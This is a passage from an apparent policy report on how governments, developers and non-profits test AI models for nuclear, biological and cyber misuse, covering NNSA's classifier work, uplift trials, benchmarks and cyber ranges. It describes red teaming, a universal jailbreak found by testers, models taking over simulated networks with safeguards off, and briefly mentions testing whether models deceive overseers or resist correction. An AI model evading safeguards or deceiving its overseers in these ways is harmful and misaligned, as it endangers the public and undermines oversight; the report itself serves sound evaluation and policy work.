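- NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from harmless talk about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see.
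- Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
- Using example prompts from NNSA, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
- NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier before repeating the cycle.

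In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were weapons prompts. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons prompt. The errors were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of weapons prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 219 weapons prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones.

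Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even though none of them caused a false alarm, the true rate could be nearly 4% by the 3/n rule. Even a low rate matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, it would produce 999 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten would be genuine.

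Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about them. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well on real traffic, but published no error rates for that traffic.

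Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. It also had a commercial reason to get on well with NNSA, which was a potential customer as well as a tester. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

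The case supports the argument about testing, since people with access to weapons secrets did the red teaming. But Anthropic built the safeguard without those secrets, so its engineers may not know why a given sign is on the list. That makes it harder for them to anticipate an attacker who asks for the same thing in an unfamiliar way.

### Biology and hacking are more open

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Universities, hospitals and drug companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and much of it is published in journals. Governments can still classify what they learn about other countries' biological weapons, but a tester can judge many laboratory questions without that intelligence.

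Developers already run serious biological tests on AI models. Clark described a comparison by Anthropic on tasks related to designing and acquiring dangerous pathogens, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about 22 points out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80. Clark wanted such tests kept private so that developers could not tailor their models to them. A company or non-profit can keep tests private without classified information, but it needs to store the answers securely because, as Stein and colleagues point out, the information that auditors collect can be harmful in the wrong hands.

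In cybersecurity, many of the best experts work for companies. After the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked it to reverse the decision. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. Some of them wanted the models back for their own defence work. But many regularly used other models to find and exploit flaws, so they were better placed to judge how much Mythos 5 added than an official who had tested only that model would have been.

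Government has an advantage in testing secret systems. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used a Mythos model to search highly sensitive government systems for vulnerabilities, and the model found some within hours. No private tester could have done this without the agencies' permission and help.

### The skills that developers have

A tester who knows the right answers also needs skill in elicitation, and developers have the most practice at that. They built the models, have seen how earlier versions behaved, and can train a new one further to bring out an ability.

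Resources explain part of the gap. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, has acknowledged that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he explains that NNSA was the leading customer for the world's most powerful computers for 30 years, but that industry now invests far more in AI. He also said that the government could not keep up if it took five to seven years to buy technology.

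Government testers can learn elicitation if developers help them. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI models with and without safeguards, documents describing how the safeguards worked, and live scores from its classifiers. The teams were in touch daily at critical times. The government testers found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that flaw. Finding it would have been harder without the company's documents and data.

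A weapons laboratory can also build its own AI skills. Lawrence Livermore and an Energy Department cybersecurity office have developed a testbed called Mjölnir, where utilities, grid operators, research organisations and others can attack their own AI models. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* explains that the testbed measures how easily someone can manipulate a model or make it leak information. Mjölnir was not designed to test whether a model knows how to build weapons, but engineers who do this work could help the laboratory's weapons scientists test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

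### Results that testers cannot explain

In a secret test, the testers can also find a danger they are not allowed to explain to the developer. Suppose a model gives eight different values for a secret quantity in repeated runs, and a weapons scientist marks one correct. If the developer sees the marks, it learns the secret. A total score for 50 questions would reveal almost nothing secret, but the developer wouldn't know which answers to block. NNSA's list of warning signs was a compromise between sharing the marks and sharing only a score.

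The White House recognises part of this problem in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs the agencies responsible for the classified cyber tests to share their assessments with AI developers. This should work for a large company that employs people with clearance, but a start-up may have nobody cleared to read the assessments.

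The public learns even less. The order does not require the government to publish its framework for working with developers (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House planned to show the details only to a select group of companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three weeks later, the National Security Agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Keeping the rules for access and confidentiality secret is much harder to justify than keeping the test questions secret, because the government could publish the rules without revealing any questions.

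The tests on classified government systems show how this secrecy can hamper public debate. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, a claim he attributed to the head of the National Security Agency. An anonymous official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment. The two accounts would justify very different policies, and outsiders cannot check either one.

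Nuclear classification rules include some protection against abuse. Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and anyone with access can challenge a decision. The agency then has 60 days to give its first response, which is reasonable for an archive but too slow to be much use to a developer that wants to release a model the following week.

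### Ways around the problem

Developers can employ people with clearance. When OpenAI announced a partnership with the national laboratories in January 2025, it said that researchers with clearance would review some of the uses and advise on AI safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. People with clearance can learn the real reason for a failed test and suggest a repair that suits the model. But they cannot share that reason with colleagues who lack clearance, so a company may need several of them, including someone senior enough to delay a release. They should help with the repair, but the government should decide whether the model has passed, because they still work for the developer.

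Another option is to run the model on government hardware, so that secret questions and answers never reach the developer. OpenAI's partnership included putting one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. According to NNSA (2026), the agency worked with Amazon Web Services to launch the first cloud system authorised across its sites to process Secret Restricted Data in June 2026. The system is meant for engineering, simulation and data analysis. NNSA has not announced any red teaming on it, but it shows that a commercial supplier can provide computing for nuclear secrets.

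A secure computer is useful for pre-deployment testing only if the new model gets there in time. If it doesn't, testers may be examining the previous version while the public uses the new one. Clark complained that a new version of a model can wait months for security approval and asked the government to approve whole families of models at once. Developers also have to trust the government with very valuable software, though the largest ones seem willing to. By June 2025, all 18 US intelligence agencies had versions of Claude made for national security work.

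Proxy tasks are unclassified problems that require much the same skills as the dangerous ones, so testers can use them without any secret material. Testers working on nuclear risks have plenty to draw on because so much basic physics and reactor technology is public. It is hard to show that a good score on the proxy predicts a good score on the real task, and only someone with access to both can do it.

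Suppose a government laboratory gives four models 100 open tasks and 50 secret ones. The models score 30%, 50%, 70% and 85% on the open tasks, and 2%, 5%, 30% and 55% on the secret ones. The laboratory could tell developers to send it any model that scores above 60% on the open tasks. Developers would learn when to ask for the secret test but almost nothing about its contents. The laboratory could save time by not giving the secret test to models with lower scores.

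Four models are too few for the laboratory to trust the cut-off completely. A developer might train its model on the open tasks and raise its score, but this would mostly lead to unnecessary tests. It would be worse to skip the secret test for a model that scores 50% on the open tasks but would do well on the secret ones, perhaps because its training data included a leaked document. The laboratory should therefore also give the secret test to a few models below the cut-off, and write new open tasks when the two sets of scores start to diverge.

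### How far the argument reaches

The argument holds almost completely for nuclear weapons. People with clearance have to write the most sensitive questions and judge the answers, and most such people work for governments or government laboratories. Developers should help with elicitation and can run the proxy tasks themselves. They also have to do the daily monitoring, because no government laboratory could read all the traffic of a popular chatbot.

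The case for relying on government expertise applies only partly to biological and chemical weapons. Governments may know which groups are trying to make a weapon and what is stopping them, and this should influence the choice of tasks. University scientists and specialised non-profits can write and grade most of the tasks once they know what to look for. An agency could brief them in general terms, much as NNSA did for Anthropic.

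In cybersecurity, the argument applies to tests on classified systems and tests that depend on secret knowledge of an adversary's methods. Private experts can do most other cybersecurity tests, and because they know competing models, they can judge uplift better than an agency working alone.

The argument hardly applies to loss of control. Testing whether a model deceives its overseers or resists correction requires knowledge of models, and developers and a few non-profits hold much of that knowledge. There is still a good case for government testing of these dangers, but it rests on independence from developers. A public body could do most of this testing without access to secret documents.

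## Testing for biological and chemical misuse

Testers collect indirect evidence of biological uplift because they can't let people try to make a weapon. They ask models questions about hazardous science and check whether models can explain why a laboratory experiment failed. They also have people write plans with a model's help, and watch beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model. The tests quick enough to repeat for every new model least resemble a real attack.

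The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were expanding their biological testing in September 2026, as executives and biosecurity experts came to think that biology would be the next field after cybersecurity to need protection from more powerful models.

### What models know

The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set that several developers use, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). A model that does badly on them will probably be little help to an attacker, provided the testers brought out its full ability. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, since a model can know the facts and still be unable to guide anyone through the work. The *Beam Model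 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own tests, says that a high chemistry score does not by itself show that a model could help make a chemical weapon.

UK AISI tests models on two private sets of questions that it wrote itself, one for biology and one for chemistry. Each set has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as designing experiments and using laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or similar experience also answered the questions to provide a human baseline. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025.

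Troubleshooting questions come closer to what a beginner would need. Someone whose experiment has failed has to work out why, and that skill usually takes years in a laboratory to learn. The best-known test of this skill is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio. About three dozen leading virologists took parts of the test and averaged 22%, well below the scores of recent models working alone, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

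The scoring helps explain why the experts did so badly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question has four to ten statements, and the answer must identify every correct one. Suppose there are five statements and each judgement is independent. An expert who judges 74% of statements correctly would then get 22% of questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), while a model that gets 58% of questions right would need to judge about 90% of statements correctly. The model is still better, but by less than the scores suggest. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

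The newest test, DualChem, covers chemistry. Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI models, released it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Experts selected the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on it.

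Scale AI also compared the models' risk ratings for each question with experts' ratings and found significant differences. Models usually answered even when they identified that their answer could do harm. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These findings are useful evidence about safeguards. Because the benchmark scores models working alone, it does not measure uplift, although Scale AI presents it partly that way.

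The table gives scores from these tests. UK AISI publishes model scores relative to expert scores, so the model percentages in its two rows are calculated from that ratio.

| Test | Written by | Questions | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry part | Academic and industry researchers | 408 | – | 59–78% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Biology questions | UK AISI | More than 280 | 38% | Up to about 61% |
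| Biology troubleshooting | UK AISI | Part of the same set | 44% | Up to about 83% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 322 | 22% | 55–61% for recent models |
| DualChem | Scale AI with CAISSI | 600 | – | About 50% in general, 67% for the best |

### Plans written with a model's help

Uplift depends on what people manage to do with a model's answers, so some testers study people. In January 2024 RAND, an American think tank, published one of the first controlled studies of this kind. Thirty-six people, from novices to experts, played attackers planning a biological attack, some with one of two AI models and others with only the internet. One model slightly lowered the quality of the plans and the other slightly raised it, and novices with a model still produced plans with major flaws. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so RAND was testing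 the models and their safeguards together. The results provide little evidence about models released almost three years later.

OpenAI published a similar trial that month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It used a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. The average gains were small and could have been due to chance, but experts gained more in accuracy than students, 0.88 points compared with 0.25 on a ten-point scale. A more recent Anthropic trial, reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, found a clear gain for 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though graders judged no plan fully workable.

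UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible version as those without one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not probabilities, and the increase in the success rate depends on how many people succeed without a model. The same ratio could mean a rise from 2% to about 9%, or from 20% to 54%.

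UK AISI uses AI models to grade the feasibility of instructions from 1 to 10, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. Its staff then had some of the instructions tried in a laboratory to see whether the scores were right. Without such a check, a planning exercise measures only how convincing a plan looks to the graders.

The study by Zhang and colleagues, who work mostly for Scale AI and SecureBio, found the largest gains. It gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had at most half an hour per question, while the beginners had ample time.

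Only ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did six of the study's eight sets, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the other two. Accuracy was also low, at about 5% without models and 17% with them, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post. The ratio between those figures is about 3.4, so the published multiple presumably comes from a statistical model and not the raw averages.

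Models working alone often did better than beginners using them. On the virology test, beginners with models scored 28%, about half of what recent models score on their own. The beginners evidently asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Beginners may therefore do better as people get used to the models, even if the models themselves stay the same.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Someone can write good instructions for an experiment and still fail to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work. All attempted a routine piece of genetic engineering, some with a reasoning model and the others with only the internet. Those with the model did somewhat better, but ten people are far too few to rule out luck.

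Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled producing a virus, but used a harmless stand-in. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

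Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, and a difference of one person is almost no evidence of an effect. The 95% confidence interval extends from a reduction of about three-quarters in the chance of success with a model to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

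The partial results slightly favour people who used models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

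Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems a little too strong, since the data are still consistent with models multiplying success by 2.5. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants who had models thought less of them by the end.

A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), suggests that much of the advice the beginners received was bad, so a lack of practical skill may not fully explain their results. It examined one task in which people had to choose materials on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having asked for the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task, which would be a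 success rate of 21% for the practical part.

But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. According to their laboratory notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, so the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. The figure for all beginners is probably lower, because people who avoided the first mistake were probably more careful in general. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

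UK AISI reports a more worrying result from its own laboratory studies, in which beginners with a model could succeed at difficult tasks and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the numbers or said how a comparison group did. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success in the task they could test. The link in UK AISI's studies might also reflect persistence, since people who keep trying ask more questions.

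### Whether written tests predict laboratory success

Sceptics say that most of the difficulty remains after success on paper. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker has to complete a series of steps, most of them physical. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%. A model that helps with only some of the steps will not raise that chance much.

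The same arithmetic can make modest help look more serious. If a model made one of the seven steps certain, the overall chance would only double, from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it instead made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the central estimate for a typical task in Active Site's trial, each step would have a 70% chance. The chance of completing all seven would then be about 8%, ten times the original. Real steps are not independent and some may get no help, so neither figure is a forecast. The number of steps a model helps with matters most, and written tests cover only the steps that people can describe in words.

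SecureBio replies that better advice will lead to better laboratory work, and that the 2025 models gave too much bad advice. SecureBio writes some of the tests in dispute, so it has an interest in defending them, but its count of failed attempts is fairly persuasive. It still lacks a trial in which beginners with 2026 models do better. Some evidence from ordinary science also supports the sceptics. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

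Written tests are therefore best used as an early warning. A model that fails written troubleshooting questions is unlikely to help a beginner troubleshoot in the laboratory, but passing them does not show that a model would be useful there. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of people with some training, who could spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. These people start much closer to being dangerous than beginners do, and OpenAI's early trial suggests that they would also gain more from using a model.

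### What governments added

Developers often hire individual specialists for biological red teaming. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), one of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, found that a chatbot gave him dangerous details he had not requested: "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." The company added safeguards, which Relman considered inadequate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. A specialist can find an alarming answer quickly but cannot measure uplift in a few conversations, and the company that hired the specialist decides how to respond.

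Jasper Götting of SecureBio disputes the idea that public information is harmless, arguing in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting a full answer to one question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. The trials can test this argument directly because their comparison groups have internet access. Their results support Götting's argument for written work but are inconclusive on laboratory work.

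Public money has let UK AISI do work that a hired specialist can't. It has tested more than 30 frontier models from several developers, so it can follow a trend over time, and it has paid for expert baselines and laboratory checks. Little of this work seems to have needed government secrets, and a well-funded non-profit with the same access to models could have done much of it.

The government's part in DualChem was smaller. CAISSI chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring people together, while Scale AI provided most of the capacity to build the test. This was a sensible division of labour, but the work was slow. The partners released their first benchmark about 20 months after announcing their agreement in February 2025. Scale AI, which presumably wants the government to request more tests, says it could easily repeat the exercise in other subjects.

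Active Site's trial depended more on money, a laboratory and 153 volunteers than on classified knowledge. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI developers' group. Each had a seat on the trial's advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it. This arrangement seems reasonable, although developers benefit from a result that makes their models look harmless.

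Repeating the trial with enough participants would be a good use of public money. If 6.6% of the comparison group succeed, a standard calculation gives about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The total, about 640 people, is four times as many as Active Site had. A trial with easier tasks, or more time to complete them, could use fewer people.

Britain has the money for something like this. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that UK AISI will receive another £120 million for testing and research. The government is also putting £100 million into a new non-profit, the AI Biosecurity Lab, but the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200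 million in computing, model credits and other support. That is fine for vaccine work, but it would be a serious conflict of interest if the lab later began to evaluate those companies' models.

### Whether publishing a test is a hazard

Publishing a biological test can help an attacker. The attacker could learn from the questions and correct answers, use a ranking to choose a model, and avoid earlier beginners' mistakes by reading a detailed account of why they failed. Publication can also make a test less useful for evaluating later models, so Scale AI withholds DualChem's data.

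But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the results, as it does with classified tests. UK AISI at first shared its findings mainly with government and AI companies. It published its trends report because it believed the public needed to know how fast models were improving. The report still gave combined results, did not compare named models, and left out details of the high-risk tasks.

UK AISI has good reason to withhold the tasks, but reporting how many beginners took part in its laboratory study and how many succeeded seems less dangerous. Without those numbers, its claim that models help in the laboratory carries little weight. Active Site was more open about its trial. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. Because the trial used a harmless stand-in, Hong and colleagues could publish the design, the numbers and the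 reasons for doubt. Other testers could also choose harmless tasks so that they can publish these details.

Withholding may also protect less than it used to. In October 2026 UK AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from the limited information in a scientific paper. To the extent that they can, anyone with a good agent can get the tool from the published method, even if the software stays private. Testers should assume the same about their own methods and check what a capable model could reconstruct from a paper before they publish it.

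### What should trigger stronger safeguards

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a beginner to cause severe harm. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that the later GPT-5.6 models have the same rating.

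Critics can fairly object that the evidence for catastrophic risk is thin and that stronger safeguards also harm people. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a disease outbreak. OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because many of those questions come from people who develop medicines and protect public health. If a written test can trigger these restrictions, and written tests exaggerate what models can do in a laboratory, the restrictions may do more harm than good.

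The best reply to the critics is that a developer that waited for a laboratory trial would always be acting on evidence about an earlier model. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and by that November new models no longer made several of the older models' mistakes. A developer can also loosen a restriction that proves unnecessary, but nobody can reverse an attack.

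This argument supports acting quickly on the results of written tests, but not keeping every restriction permanently. A reasonable rule would be to add safeguards when a model clearly beats experts at troubleshooting, then use laboratory trials to decide whether to relax them. The trials would have to be large enough to detect a worrying effect, so a result like Active Site's should not be grounds for relaxing safeguards. In the meantime, developers can reduce the burden on legitimate researchers by vetting them and giving them fuller access, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do.

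Safeguards that depend on a company's control of its model don't work once anybody can download it. The developer of a downloadable model has to act before release, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data. UK AISI tested this on downloadable protein models and found that it selectively removed the dangerous abilities, but that further training might restore them. The threshold for downloadable models should therefore be lower, and the developer should have the test results before publishing the weights, because it can't add a filter afterwards.

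## Testing for cyber misuse

Cyber testers can come much closer to a real attack than biological testers can. They can simulate a company network on their own computers, let a model attack it and see whether the model takes control. They also set challenges that each measure one skill, and have models search real software for unknown flaws. Simulated attacks are dangerous because a model that can break into a simulated network may also be able to get out of the simulation.

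### Puzzles, networks and real software

An isolated challenge works like the capture-the-flag exercise that UK AISI gave Mythos 5. A program can check whether the model has retrieved the target data, so testers repeat the challenge and report the share of attempts that succeed. UK AISI averages the results of five runs, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens.

The best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks in 2024, according to a UK AISI statement in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, completed such tasks 73% of the time.

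Real attackers have to chain dozens of steps across many computers, which can take experts weeks. Testers check whether a model can do this on a cyber range, a simulated network. On The Last Ones, a UK AISI range, a full takeover takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Testers count the attempts that end in a takeover. They also plot the number of steps completed against the number of tokens used, which shows partial progress. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gets stuck early. A model may get further with more tokens, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens the model was allowed to use.

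The most realistic test is to have a model search real software for flaws that nobody has reported (zero-days). It is also the hardest to score, because someone has to confirm each flaw the model reports and nobody knows how many it missed. Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found two during pre-release testing and combined them, according to the security company MindFort. These counts don't establish which model is better at finding flaws, because they depend on how much software each developer searched and for how long.

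### Why scores age so fast

A test can no longer separate strong models once they all get perfect scores. ExploitBench gives a model 20 known, serious flaws from 13 releases of the Chrome browser and checks whether it can write working code to exploit them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Astra scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, but Astra may also have learned about the older ones in training, since researchers often publish explanations of flaws once a fix is available.

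Isolated challenges can also make two very different models look alike. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial testing company Irregular, reports that Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94% and 85%. On UK AISI's hardest range, however, Astra succeeded in every run it finished and Sol never succeeded. Small differences add up over a long attack. A model that gets 94% of steps right would complete 32 in a row only about 14% of the time (0.94³² ≈ 0.14) if it could not retry.

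Testers can update a set of isolated challenges whenever new flaws are discovered, but building a new range takes much longer. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest one, Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

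That forecast was bad but understandable. UK AISI cites results implying that models' ability on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 during a five-month build (2^(5/4.2) ≈ 2.3), so a range that looks impossibly hard when work on it starts may be about the right difficulty when it opens.

### The latest British and American results

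Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Last Ones was weakly defended and had a planted route to a takeover, but Zero Energy has stronger defences and no such route. The model starts without login details and must gain administrative control of the research systems.

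UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The table lists them alongside other results published in 2026.

| Test | Tester and month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level isolated challenges | UK AISI, April | Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time |
| The Last Ones | UK AISI, May | A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
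| Cooling Tower, a second range | UK AISI, May | The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Assessment of Kimi K3 | CAISI and UK AISI, July | Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall; top US models averaged 76.2% |
| Zero Energy | UK AISI, December | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this range, so its true success rate is probably at least 78%, by the same reasoning as for failed attacks (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

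Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved them.

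In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He adds, however, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test shows what the models can do alone, but UK AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, so it provides little evidence about uplift.

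NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, appears to be the most recent cyber result from the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then still called CAISI. The tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, included ExploitBench, which was still hard enough to be useful. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), the assessment does not name the US models in the comparison. The 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and their average is large enough to show that Kimi K3 was well behind, but outsiders cannot track whether the gap is closing without knowing which models were averaged.

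### Executive Order 14409

The US government's newer cyber tests are classified. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos Preview had alarmed governments, banks and utilities. The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to design two things with help from other agencies. One was a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for developers, which works in four steps:

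1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The trusted partners get the model before its wider release.

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. NIST has only a consulting role in the benchmark, even though it houses the government's AI testing centre.

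The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a developer has to publish a result or disclose that a test took place. OpenAI did say that it had submitted Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

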